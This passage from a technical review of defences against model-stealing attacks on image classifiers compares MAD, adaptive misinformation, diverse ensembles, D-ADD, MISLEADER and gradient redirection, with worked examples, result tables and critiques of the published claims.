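To measure the angle during training, Orekondy and colleagues trained a clone of their CIFAR-10 classifier on one image at a time. They computed each perturbation using the clone's exact weights, which a real defender would not know. The average angle was 4.4° at ε = 0.1, 15.9° at 0.5, 24.9° at 1.0 and 114.7° at 2.0. The average step pointed backwards only at ε = 2.0, the largest distortion possible, and there the clone's test loss rose as training went on.

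A step 25° off course still makes about 91% of the original progress per unit of length. So at budgets a service could tolerate, MAD mostly slows the clone's movement toward the clean answers rather than reversing it. The lasting damage probably comes from where training ends, because the clone is learning to reproduce the returned vectors, and some of them give the wrong class the highest probability.

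In a second experiment, the defender computed the perturbations on a proxy, and the clone trained in the usual way on Knockoff Nets queries. The average angle at ε = 1 was between 34° and 38° on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so the proxy gives the defence considerable influence over a clone it has never seen. At ε = 2, the average angle on CIFAR-10 was 76.5°, down from 114.7° in the first experiment. The two experiments used different training settings, so this gap only roughly measures what the defender loses by not knowing the clone.

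### Six protected models and four attacks

The main experiments cover the six protected models whose undefended results appear in the earlier comparison of query sources. Orekondy and colleagues attacked each model with the original Jacobian procedure, two variants of it by Juuti and colleagues, and Knockoff Nets, using 50,000 queries per attack. For Knockoff Nets, they queried the MNIST model with handwritten letters, the FashionMNIST model with letters and digits, the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 images, and the birds and Caltech256 models with ImageNet photographs. The larger clones started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or a smaller version of it, with a new last layer.

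Overall, they report that clone accuracy fell by 30 to 53% on MNIST and 13 to 28% on the bird classifier, while the service's accuracy fell by 1 to 2%. Their individual figures show that these are percentage points. The range for the birds can't include the two weakest attacks, because their clones reached only 6.8% and 3.9% accuracy without any defence. The table gives the three results they report in full, and the change in the clone's error rate calculated from them, all in per cent.

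| Protected model and attack | Clone, no defence | Clone, MAD | Service's loss of accuracy | Clone's error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Jacobian variant | 87.3 | 35.7 | under 1 | 5 |
| MNIST, Knockoff Nets | 99.1 | 69.8 | under 1 | 34 |
| Birds, Knockoff Nets | 65.1 | 41.9 | 2 | 1.7 |

These reductions are large for a defence that lowers the service's accuracy so little, and they hold against the strongest of the four attacks. But the clone of the bird classifier still classifies 41.9% of test images correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 species.

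### The figure of 85 times

In the abstract of *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy and colleagues make a larger claim, that MAD multiplies the attacker's error rate by up to 85 "with minimal impact on the utility for benign users". They don't name the dataset or the budget there. Orekondy (2020) repeats the figure in his doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Controlling Leakage in Machine Learning*, again without naming the dataset or budget.

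The claimed 85-fold increase in error rate must refer to the Knockoff Nets clone of the MNIST classifier. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow 85-fold only if it starts below about 1.2%. Without the defense, this clone had an error rate of 0.9%, while every other clone's was above 10% and so could not grow even 10-fold. An 85-fold increase implies an error rate of about 76%, or an accuracy of about 24%.

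The exact operating point is still unknown. At the one the paper describes for this attack, where the service loses less than 1% of its accuracy, the clone's error rate rises 34-fold. An accuracy of 24% would be a drop of about 75 points, but the paper's conclusion gives 65 points as the largest reduction that does not significantly affect the service. So either the 85-fold increase affects the service more than the abstract suggests, or one of the two figures is wrong. The factor also depends heavily on how easy MNIST is. On the much harder task of classifying birds, a drop of 23 points multiplies the error rate by only 1.7.

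### Comparison with reverse sigmoid and random noise

Orekondy and colleagues compared MAD with three other defences against Knockoff Nets: reverse sigmoid, random noise added to the scores, and DP-SGD. DP-SGD is a training method that adds noise to the protected model's gradients to hide individual training examples. They included it to see whether protecting the training data would also protect the model.

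MAD usually did the same harm with less distortion, especially at small budgets. On MNIST, it lowered the clone's accuracy below 80% at a distortion of 0.95, while reverse sigmoid and random noise needed about 1.5.

Of the two defences meant to keep the top label, MAD-argmax usually needed less distortion than reverse sigmoid. Both reduced the clone's accuracy by at least 20% on every dataset when the attacker trained on the returned probabilities. Reverse sigmoid mostly makes the probabilities more even, while MAD-argmax moves probability to a few chosen classes. The difference shows in the entropy of the returned vectors, which measures how evenly the probability is spread and has a maximum of 3.32 bits for ten classes. On MNIST, at a distortion of 1.0, entropy averaged 3.02 bits under reverse sigmoid, about as much as an even split over eight classes, and 1.79 bits under MAD-argmax, about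 as much as an even split over three or four.

MAD also gave the service a better tradeoff between its own accuracy and the clone's than random noise or DP-SGD did. With MAD, the service lost about 1% of its accuracy when it pushed the clone's accuracy below 70%. The paper reports significant degradation for the other two methods, with figures of 39% for DP-SGD and 56.4% for random noise, but it is unclear whether these are the remaining accuracy or the amount lost.

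### The case against keeping every label

The case for letting MAD return wrong labels rests on a test of the most extreme label-preserving defence, which returns only the top label. This defence reduced the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets attacker's clone by 0.2% on CIFAR-10. Rounding the probabilities or hiding the smaller ones gives the attacker at least as much information as the label alone, so neither defence could do much better on a task like this. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that existing defences are largely ineffective.

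The conclusion is convincing for CIFAR-10 but much less so for the birds, where the attacker lost 23.4%. If that figure is in percentage points, as most of the paper's figures are, returning only labels harmed the clone as much as MAD did (23.2 points), without giving any wrong labels. One likely reason is that 50,000 queries give an average of only 250 labels per species.

Results for Caltech256 fall in between. Orekondy reports that clones trained on labels reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of clones trained on full probabilities. The ratio rose to 0.91 when the service returned the two largest probabilities and to 0.96 when it returned the largest five. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places had little effect, with a ratio of 0.99. Returning only labels therefore gives some protection on this task, but adding a second probability removes much of it.

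In the paper's experiments, returning only labels caused a distortion of about 1, give or take 0.5. MAD-argmax can stay well below that, but the label-only bound still applies to it. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker discarded the probabilities, clones of services defended by MAD-argmax or reverse sigmoid recovered up to the full accuracy of a clone of an undefended service.

Against MAD, the same attacker still lost 9 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is the clearest benefit of allowing wrong labels, since the attacker can't remove the errors by using only the top label. The paper does not give the service's own loss at that point. It treats budgets of 0.95 to 0.99 as reasonable for CIFAR-10 because the service stays within 10% of its original accuracy. That limit is much looser than the 1 to 2% in the headline results, and a service that reached it would lose about as much accuracy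 as the attacker.

### What else the attacker can try

Orekondy and colleagues tried several other ways around MAD on CIFAR-10, and none worked better than training on labels:

- Building the clone on ResNet-34, DenseNet or AlexNet instead of the protected model's architecture.
- Sending each image several times, either unchanged or with random crops and flips.
- Training with Adam or Adagrad, optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight.

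Querying the same image repeatedly cannot help the attacker, because the proxy is fixed and the solver uses no randomness, so the defense returns the same probabilities each time. An attacker who changes the clone's optimizer or architecture still trains it on the same poisoned vectors.

The paper's tests did not include a recovery attack, even though the solver makes one fairly easy. As long as the budget is too small to reach the corner, class k gains exactly ε/2 and the other classes together lose that amount in proportion to their probabilities, so the ratios among them stay the same. An attacker who knows ε and can identify class k can subtract ε/2 from that entry and scale up the rest to recover the clean vector exactly.

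In the table, the returned vector is (0.30, 0.15, 0.55) with ε = 0.9. The class that gained 0.45 must now have at least 0.45, so it must be class 3. Subtracting 0.45 from its entry leaves 0.10, and doubling the other two entries recovers the original answer, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). With ε = 0.6, the returned vector (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) could have come from either (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so the attacker would have to guess or use the clone to decide. At the budgets that the paper recommends for CIFAR-10, at most two classes can have enough probability to be the one that gained ε/2. The attacker can also estimate ε from the answers, because when the solver picks a class with almost no clean probability, the returned probability for that class is almost exactly ε/2.

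## Adaptive misinformation for unfamiliar inputs

MAD uses the same distortion budget for every answer, so a defender who wants to harm clones more must also give customers more wrong labels. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (CVPR 2020), Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi tried to direct the wrong labels mainly at attackers. The service returns clean probabilities when an input resembles the protected model's training data, and a deliberately wrong answer when it does not.

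### The out-of-distribution assumption

The defence relies on customers and attackers sending different kinds of input. Kariyappa and Qureshi claim that all existing attacks use out-of-distribution queries, whether unrelated photographs or synthetic images.

They also claim that a defender can detect these queries from the protected model's own confidence. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they found that the top clean probability was usually high for held-out test images and much lower for queries from Knockoff Nets and from Jacobian-based augmentation.

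Neural networks can be confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, so the defender also trains the protected model to be unsure about them. This technique, called outlier exposure, adds a second dataset of unrelated images and a second term to the training loss:

L(t, y(x)) + λ L(U, y(x′))

Here x is an ordinary training image with label t, x′ is an unrelated image, U is the uniform distribution over the classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Kariyappa and Qureshi used ImageNet photographs as the unrelated images for CIFAR-10 and indoor scenes for a 17-class flower classifier. The defender therefore has to retrain the protected model, which reverse sigmoid and MAD do not require.

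### Detector, misinformation model and switch

The detector treats an input as familiar if its highest clean probability, y_max, is above a threshold τ, and as out-of-distribution otherwise.

The wrong answers come from a second network, the misinformation model. The defender trains it on the protected model's labelled data with a reversed loss, −log(1 − mₜ), where mₜ is the probability the misinformation model gives to the correct class. The loss is zero when mₜ is zero and grows without limit as mₜ approaches one, so the network learns to give the correct class a low probability. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

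A switch then mixes the clean probabilities y with the misinformation model's output m:

ỹ = (1 − α)y + αm, where α = 1/(1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1000. The gate in the later variant of reverse sigmoid has the same form with the opposite sign.

Suppose a service with the classes dog, wolf and truck uses τ = 0.8. The table follows three photographs through the switch.

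| Photograph | Clean probabilities | Misinformation model | α | Returned probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear picture of a dog | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.02, 0.18, 0.80) | about 0 | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) |
| A teapot | (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) | (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) | about 1 | (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) |
| A dog just above the threshold | (0.801, 0.150, 0.049) | (0.02, 0.68, 0.30) | 0.27 | (0.59, 0.29, 0.12) |

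The customer who sent the clear picture gets the protected model's exact answer. The attacker who sent the teapot gets "wolf" when the protected model predicted "dog", so a clone trained on that answer learns a label the protected model didn't predict. The third row shows a real mixture of the two kinds of answer, which is rare because α lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only when y_max is within 0.005 of the threshold.

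A higher τ sends more inputs to the misinformation model, which makes the clone less accurate but also gives customers fewer correct answers. The paper's text reverses this relationship, but its equations are clear. Kariyappa and Qureshi plot service accuracy against clone accuracy as τ varies, but do not recommend a value.

### Why discarding the probabilities does not help

Adaptive misinformation is not subject to the label-only bound because it changes the top label on unfamiliar inputs, so an attacker who discards the probabilities still gets wrong labels. The defense also has no distortion budget, so the probabilities it returns to a suspected attacker can be as far from the clean ones as the simplex allows.

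Customers whose inputs resemble the test set lose little accuracy. The misinformation model is almost always wrong on familiar inputs, so the service's accuracy falls by roughly the share of test inputs that it used to classify correctly and now sends to the misinformation model. If accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, the service newly misclassifies fewer than about one test image in 200.

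Kariyappa and Qureshi found that, with Knockoff Nets queries, a clone trained only on labels was worse than one trained on the full returned probabilities. With Jacobian-based queries, training only on labels sometimes worked better for the attacker, and adaptive misinformation then performed only as well as MAD or slightly better. These tests predate stronger label-only attacks such as Black-Box Dissector.

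They also argue that an attacker can learn nothing about the clean answers from the wrong ones, because the two are uncorrelated. Their evidence is that on MNIST, at equal service accuracy, the returned probabilities are further from the clean ones in Hellinger distance than MAD's are. But two answers can be far apart and still be related. With two classes, a network trained to avoid the correct class returns the opposite label, which is as far from the truth as possible, yet an attacker who knows this can flip it to recover the correct label. With 17 kinds of flower, a wrong label rules out only one, so it leaks much less.

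An attacker could also try to pick out the genuine answers by keeping only the confident ones, since answers from the protected model always have a top probability above τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept that this would improve the clone but expect it to need many more queries, because few of the attacker's inputs pass the detector. They suggest making the two networks equally confident, either by sharpening the misinformation model's output or by smoothing the protected model's. On inputs that the detector accepts, only smoothing would reduce the confidence information that honest customers receive.

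### Results against two attacks

The experiments used MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 17-flower dataset, on which the undefended models were 99.4%, 91.5%, 93.6% and 98.2% accurate. The Knockoff Nets attacker sent 50,000 queries, using images of handwritten characters against the MNIST and FashionMNIST models, CIFAR-100 against the CIFAR-10 model, and ImageNet against the flower model. The Jacobian attacker started with 150 real images and expanded the set over six rounds. Each clone had the same architecture as the protected model, and the CIFAR-10 and flower clones started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

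In their abstract, Kariyappa and Qureshi report that adaptive misinformation lowers the clone's accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. The best-known comparison with MAD uses a different operating point. On the flower dataset, the Knockoff Nets clone reached 63.6% accuracy under MAD and 14.3% under adaptive misinformation, with the service at about 91% under both defences. Adaptive misinformation therefore harmed the clone more for the same loss of service accuracy, but that loss was about 7 percentage points, since the undefended classifier had 98.2% accuracy.

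At high settings, MAD also reduced the service's accuracy to zero in these tests, while the clones on MNIST and the flowers stayed near 50%. The clones probably did better because MAD's returned vectors still contain much of the clean answer, whereas the misinformation model's answers contain none of it. For example, if MAD returns a probability of 0.45 for the correct class on several similar images, and 0.55 for a different wrong class on each, the service is wrong every time, but a clone that averages over the images still ranks the correct class first.

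Adaptive misinformation is also much cheaper to run than MAD, because it needs only one extra forward pass and less than doubles the computation.

The defence does much less against data-free attacks. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 against seven such attacks. It lowered the clone's accuracy by only 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 94.0% to 88.2% under the strongest attack, and lowered the service's own accuracy by 0.9 points. Some of these attacks favour images on which the protected model is confident, and those images pass a detector that relies only on confidence. The attacker can also send 20 million queries, so even a small share of genuine answers adds up to a large training set.

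### Unusual customers and well-supplied attackers

The defense depends on how well confidence separates honest queries from attack queries. *D-ADD* measured this with a plain maximum-confidence detector, apparently without outlier exposure, so the detector in adaptive misinformation may do better. *D-ADD* set the threshold to accept 95% of honest queries, and the table shows the share of attack queries that also passed.

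| Protected model | Honest queries | Attack queries | Attack queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | its own test images | FashionMNIST | 5% |
| MNIST | digits from another collection (USPS) | FashionMNIST | 57% |
| FashionMNIST | its own test images | MNIST | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | its own test images | CIFAR-100 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs from another collection (STL-10) | CIFAR-100 | 58% |
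| CIFAR-100 | its own test images | CIFAR-10 | 60% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who sends 50,000 queries would get about 17,000 genuine answers. The USPS and STL-10 rows are closer to real use, because customers' images rarely come from the same source as the provider's training data. A different camera or background lowers the model's confidence on legitimate inputs. The defender can then lower the threshold and give genuine answers to more than half of the attacker's queries, or keep the threshold and give wrong answers to more customers.

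These wrong answers are worse than ordinary mistakes because they hide the classifier's uncertainty. An undefended classifier often returns a low confidence for an unusual input, and a careful customer can then send the case to a person. Adaptive misinformation replaces these low-confidence answers. The husky from the earlier example, with clean probabilities of (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), would fall below a threshold of 0.8, and the customer might receive a confident "truck". If the defender sharpens the misinformation model to hide it from attackers, customers will also find the wrong answers harder to notice. A standard accuracy test misses most of this harm because it contains few unusual inputs.

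The assumption also fails when the attacker has suitable images. Lee and colleagues gave their attacker unlabelled images from the same dataset as the protected model's training images. Adaptive misinformation would answer nearly all of these with clean probabilities, so the attacker would do about as well as with no defence. *D-ADD* argues that such an attacker has no need to steal, since anyone with enough in-distribution data could train a comparable model by other means. That holds if the data is labelled, but a hospital's competitor might have plenty of unlabelled scans and no cheap way to get them diagnosed except through a service that labels them for a fraction of a cent each.

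Small collections of images are also useful to an attacker. In the *D-ADD* experiments, a clone trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the usual training set, reached 70.5% accuracy, and one trained on 600 MNIST images reached 91.9%. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites a more general argument by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that extraction is inevitable, even with labels only and randomized defences, because any reasonably accurate model leaks information through its answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi similarly concede that an attacker with unlimited queries could clone their whole system, including the detector, so they claim only to raise the number of queries needed.

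### An ensemble that disagrees about unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, removed the detector and the threshold. Their service runs several classifiers that agree on familiar inputs and disagree on others. Only one classifier answers each query, and the service returns its probabilities unmodified.

The defender trains the classifiers together. An ordinary cross-entropy loss makes each accurate on the labelled training data, and a diversity loss pushes their answers apart on a separate set of unrelated images:

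log Σ exp(cos(yᵃ, yᵇ)), summed over all pairs of classifiers a and b

The cosine of two probability vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when no class has probability in both. Five classifiers form ten pairs, so the loss is log(10e) ≈ 3.30 if all five return the same probabilities and log 10 ≈ 2.30 if no two give any probability to the same class. In the second case, at most one of the five can have the same top label as an undefended model.

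The choice of classifier depends on the image. If it were random, an attacker could send the same image repeatedly, collect all five classifiers' outputs and average them. An ordinary cryptographic hash would have the same weakness, because changing one pixel would select a different classifier. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore use a small, secret network, trained on an unrelated classification task, whose output barely changes when someone crops, rotates or recolours the image. Their hash combines this network's top class with a coarse measure of its confidence. The remainder after dividing the hash by the number of classifiers determines which classifier's output is returned.

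For example, suppose the secret network has ten classes, numbered from 0. If it assigns an image to class 3 with probability 0.8, the hash is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so the third classifier answers. If the probability were below 0.55, the hash would be 6 and the second classifier would answer.

To the attacker, neighbouring unfamiliar images seem to follow unrelated rules. A clone that tries to fit them all learns a convoluted boundary that generalizes poorly to the real task. Like adaptive misinformation, this defense corrupts the top labels too, so the label-only bound does not apply.

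The experiments (Georgia Tech, 2021) used an ensemble of five classifiers. The service's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of a single model's on all five datasets tested. Against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, the clone's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 51.3% on MNIST and from 85.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10. The ensemble did little against Jacobian-based queries, lowering the clone's accuracy from 88.5% to 79.0% on MNIST and from 73.3% to 72.3% on FashionMNIST. This is probably because these queries start from real images and stay close enough to them for the classifiers to give similar predictions.

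This defense still assumes that attackers mostly send unfamiliar inputs. It also assumes that classifiers trained to disagree on one set of unrelated images will disagree on the attacker's images too. An honest customer who sends an unusual input gets a prediction from one of several classifiers trained to disagree on such inputs. That prediction is less harmful than one from a network trained to be wrong, but still worse than a single model's.

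### Recognizing generated images

Data-free attackers send synthetic images instead of photographs, and Yang and colleagues use this to detect them. Image generators enlarge small internal arrays into full-size pictures, which leaves faint traces that photographs lack. The detector passes each query through a pretrained network, the discriminator from the image generator StyleGAN, and computes the gradient of the discriminator's summed output with respect to the pixels. This removes most of the picture's content and keeps the traces. Three classifiers then examine the gradient, each trained on images from a different source (a data-free attack, a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model). If any of them classifies the image as synthetic, the service treats the query as malicious.

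The service mildly perturbs its answer to a malicious query by adding the same number r to every class probability and rescaling, which gives (p + r)/(1 + Kr) for K classes. With ten classes and r = 0.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.233 and a probability of 0.011 becomes 0.085. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted label stays the same. The perturbation is also very easy to undo. In this example, an attacker who knows r multiplies by 6 and subtracts 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know r can work out r from the smallest returned probabilities, which are close to r/(1 + Kr).

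Most of the protection comes from cutting off the account. Once a user has sent 50,000 queries, the service stops answering if it has flagged more than half of them as malicious. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack's clone scored 94.0% with no defence, 61.2% with the perturbation alone, 17.9% with the cutoff alone, and 14.9% with both.

The defence stopped the attacker after 0.25% of the 20 million planned queries. Spread over 400 accounts, the same attack would stay within the limit, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot resist collusion between accounts. The defence also assumes that only attackers send generated images. It would therefore block a company that uses the classifier to sort computer-generated product pictures, and miss a Knockoff Nets attacker who sends ordinary photographs.

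### Judging an account by its recent queries

A single odd image says little about its sender, but a run of them says more. *D-ADD* keeps a window of each account's last 16 or 32 queries and compares them as a group with the training data. The comparison uses the protected model's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the final layer. For each class, the defender stores the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training features. The service computes the same quantities, μ′ and Σ′, for the window's queries that the model assigns to that class, and then the squared Fréchet distance between the two:

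d = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class, so an honest customer who sends only three of the ten classes is compared only with those three. The service also moves each query's features part of the way toward the class means, in proportion to the predicted probabilities. This lowers the score more for an honest customer's images from a different source than for unrelated images. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

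In Lee and colleagues' experiments, random noise failed because a clone could average it out. With adaptive misinformation, the noise isn't added to a clean answer, so averaging can't recover one.

Pooling the queries makes detection much more accurate. At a threshold that accepts 95% of honest CIFAR-10 queries, 0.03% of the attack queries pass, compared with 34% for the confidence detector. When the honest queries are STL-10 photographs instead, 5.7% of the attack queries pass, compared with 58%. The next table gives *D-ADD*'s figures for the accuracy, in per cent, of Knockoff Nets clones trained on returned probabilities.

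| Task of the protected model | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | Diverse ensemble | *D-ADD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 | 83.5 | 51.3 | 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 48.7 | 27.5 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 3.2 |
| 17 flowers | 82.4 | 27.2 | 30.2 | 6.9 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The ensemble's figures for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 match those in the 2021 paper, so they probably come from there rather than from a new experiment, and the undefended clones in that paper were less accurate. Still, adaptive misinformation looks much weaker here than in its own paper, with no visible effect on CIFAR-100. The account-based defence reduces every clone's accuracy to close to that of guessing, and it did the same against a label-only attack. The service lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, although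 the text gives the loss as less than 0.1%.

An attacker who knows about the window might mix in real images to make the queries look legitimate. With 500 real CIFAR-10 images spread among the surrogate queries, the clone reached 11.0% accuracy, and with 5,000 it reached 27.5%. This was far below the 70.5% mentioned above, which came from training on the 5,000 real images alone. The test shows that the defence still works when real images are mixed with surrogate queries, but it leaves open the simpler attack of sending only in-distribution images.

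The other assumption is that one account means one user. A new account's window starts full of training images so that new customers are not misjudged, and an attacker's first few queries presumably benefit too. If each new account yielded ten genuine answers, 50,000 answers would take 5,000 accounts. *D-ADD* also expects evasion to require thousands of accounts, but how serious an obstacle that is depends on how carefully the provider checks who signs up. MAD does not have this problem because it treats every query alike.

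### Protection without the assumption

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, reject the assumption that attackers' queries are out-of-distribution. They argue that providers now train large models on broad public data, and attackers can collect similar data, so no detector can reliably tell attackers' queries from legitimate ones. Their service answers every query with a replacement for the protected model, which they train to be accurate but hard to imitate.

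Training alternates between two networks. A simulated clone first learns to match the replacement on augmented training images, which are cropped, flipped, distorted or recoloured to stand in for the attacker's unknown queries. The replacement then takes a step that lowers

L_service − λ L_clone

where L_service measures its error against the true labels and the original model's answers on ordinary training images, and L_clone measures how badly the simulated clone matches it on the augmented ones. The weight λ is small, between 0.001 and 0.1. The defender trains three replacements with different architectures in this way, and the service returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues chose different architectures because, in their tests, a clone copied a single replacement best when it had the same architecture.

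On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the accuracy of a clone produced by a data-free attack that used the returned probabilities from 87.4% to 40.7%. The service's own accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%, a gain attributed to the ensemble. Knockoff Nets produced a clone with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 68.5% when the diverse ensemble was the defense. The label-only attack from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* still produced a clone with 71.0% accuracy, down from 84.7%. Most of the protection therefore comes from altering the probabilities, which an attacker can ignore.

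These attacks all use synthetic images or a surrogate dataset, so they do not test the case that motivated the defence, an attacker with data like the provider's own. The theory bounds how far results on a finite sample can differ from results on the full distribution, but it does not show that a clone must be poor. Training can make the replacement model harder to imitate on augmented images, but the service still has to label real images correctly. An attacker with unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs would get the right top label from the replacement about 95% of the time, slightly more often than from the original model.

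## Gradient redirection toward a chosen target

MAD turns the clone's training step as far as possible from its original direction. Mantas Mazeika, Bo Li and David Forsyth, in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, instead have the defender pick a direction first and then choose the probabilities that push the clone furthest along it. They call this gradient redirection. It makes the best probabilities easy to calculate exactly, and in principle it gives the defender some control over what the clone learns, beyond making it worse.

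### A steering score for each class

The chosen direction v is a list of numbers, one for each of the clone's weights. A clone trained on the returned vector ỹ takes the step Gᵀỹ, where row k of G is the gradient of log fₖ. The defender looks for the ỹ that maximizes

⟨Gᵀỹ, v⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. As with MAD, ỹ must be a valid probability vector and its distortion must not exceed the budget ε. The top label may change.

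Regrouping the terms gives

⟨Gᵀỹ, v⟩ = Σₖ ỹₖcₖ, where cₖ = ⟨row k of G, v⟩

The number cₖ, which can be called the steering score of class k, is the rate at which the clone's log-probability for class k rises as its weights move along v. The objective is linear in the returned probabilities, so a given amount of probability on class k contributes the same amount to the objective however the rest is distributed. MAD's objective lacks this property because it divides each step by the step's length.

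Moving probability from one class to another counts twice towards the distortion, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A budget of ε can therefore move ε/2, and the best way to use it is simple:

1. Rank the classes by steering score.
2. Add ε/2 to the class with the highest score, or raise it to 1 if there is less room than that.
3. Take the same amount from the class with the lowest score. If that class runs out, continue with the next lowest.

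Suppose the clean vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the steering scores are (−1, 2, 3) and ε is 0.4. The defender moves 0.2 from class 1 to class 3 and returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The objective rises from 0.3 to 1.1, because each unit of probability moved adds 3 − (−1) = 4. Class 1 still has the highest probability, but its lead has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1.

| Budget ε | Returned probabilities | Objective | Top label |
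|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.3 | class 1 |
| 0.4 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1.1 | class 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 1.3 | tie between 1 and 3 |
| 0.8 | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | 1.9 | class 3 |
| 1.4 | (0.00, 0.20, 0.80) | 2.8 | class 3 |

In the last row, class 1 has run out, so the final 0.1 comes from class 2.

With a budget of 0.4, MAD's solver would move the probabilities towards the corner for class 3 and return about (0.47, 0.23, 0.30). It adds the same 0.2 to class 3 but takes part of it from class 2, whose probability was already helping to move the clone along v, so the objective reaches only 0.9.

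A perturbation with a distortion of ε can shrink the gap between two classes' probabilities by at most ε. An answer therefore keeps its label if its top two clean probabilities differ by more than the budget, so at small budgets only fairly uncertain answers can change theirs. The perturbation can also keep the right label but overstate the confidence in it. If the scores in the example were (3, 2, −1), the defender would return (0.8, 0.2, 0), which is more confident than the clean answer.

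### Why no other answer does better

An exchange argument proves that these three steps find the best answer. Suppose the best answer gave the highest-scoring class less probability than step 2 does. Then either some of the budget would be unused, or some of the added probability would go to other classes. In both cases the defender could shift more probability to the highest-scoring class within the same budget and raise the objective, so that answer was not the best.

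The same reasoning covers step 3. If probability were taken from one class while a lower-scoring class still had some, taking it from the lower-scoring class instead would raise the objective. Once the lowest class is empty, the same problem remains with one fewer class and less probability to remove, so the result follows by induction. The slowest part is sorting the classes, which takes time proportional to K log K for K classes. Mazeika and colleagues compare the method to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the most valuable goods per kilogram first and may take part of an item.

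The paper's "provably optimal" guarantee covers only a single training step, taken by a model whose weights the defender knows, along a direction the defender has already chosen. It doesn't show that this direction harms the clone, or that the proxy's scores match the clone's. But the algorithm uses only the ranking of the scores, so a mismatch that preserves the ranking has no effect. For example, scores of (−1, 0, 50) would have given the same answers in the table.

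### Avoiding one backward pass per class

MAD computes the whole matrix G on the proxy, which takes one backward pass per class. Gradient redirection needs only the K steering scores, and it gets them without ever building G:

1. Run the query through the proxy and compute the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for the vector ỹ. With its sign reversed, this is the step Gᵀỹ.
2. Take the inner product of that step with v, which gives a single number.
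3. Differentiate that number with respect to each entry of ỹ. Since the number equals Σₖ ỹₖcₖ, the derivatives are the steering scores.

Step 3 uses double backpropagation, which differentiates through a gradient calculation. According to the conference slides for *How to Steer Your Adversary*, this takes about as much computation as three additional forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. The saving would be largest for a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, but all the experiments used image classifiers.

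The running times below are seconds per query on an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. GRAD² is the full defence built on gradient redirection.

| Task | MAD | GRAD² | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 3.75 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.21 | 0.28 | 4.32 |
| Birds (200 classes) | 2.66 | 0.42 | 6.33 |

The speed-up is real but smaller than expected from the number of passes. GRAD² also takes seven times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even though the images are the same size and the networks differ only in their last layer. The loop that takes probability from one class after another might explain this difference, but double backpropagation can't. A time of 0.42 seconds per answer is a lot for a busy service, whereas reverse sigmoid adds almost no time.

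### How GRAD² chooses its direction

The obvious choice for v is the opposite of the clean training step, which comes close to MAD's aim. Gradient redirection with this v beat MAD even on MAD's own measure, the angle between the two steps. This can happen because MAD's shortcut only moves the clean vector straight toward a corner of the probability simplex. For the clean vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a uniform proxy and a budget of 0.6, MAD returns (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and turns the last-layer step by 83°. Gradient redirection returns (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) and turns it by 143°.

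But the opposite of the clean step differs from image to image, so the pushes partly cancel when the clone adds up its steps. Mazeika and colleagues therefore set v to a vector of ones for every query, so that every answer pushes all of the clone's weights upwards. In their tests, this coordinated version raised the clone's error substantially more than the version that opposed each clean step. A constant v also lets the service process many queries in one batch without changing the answers.

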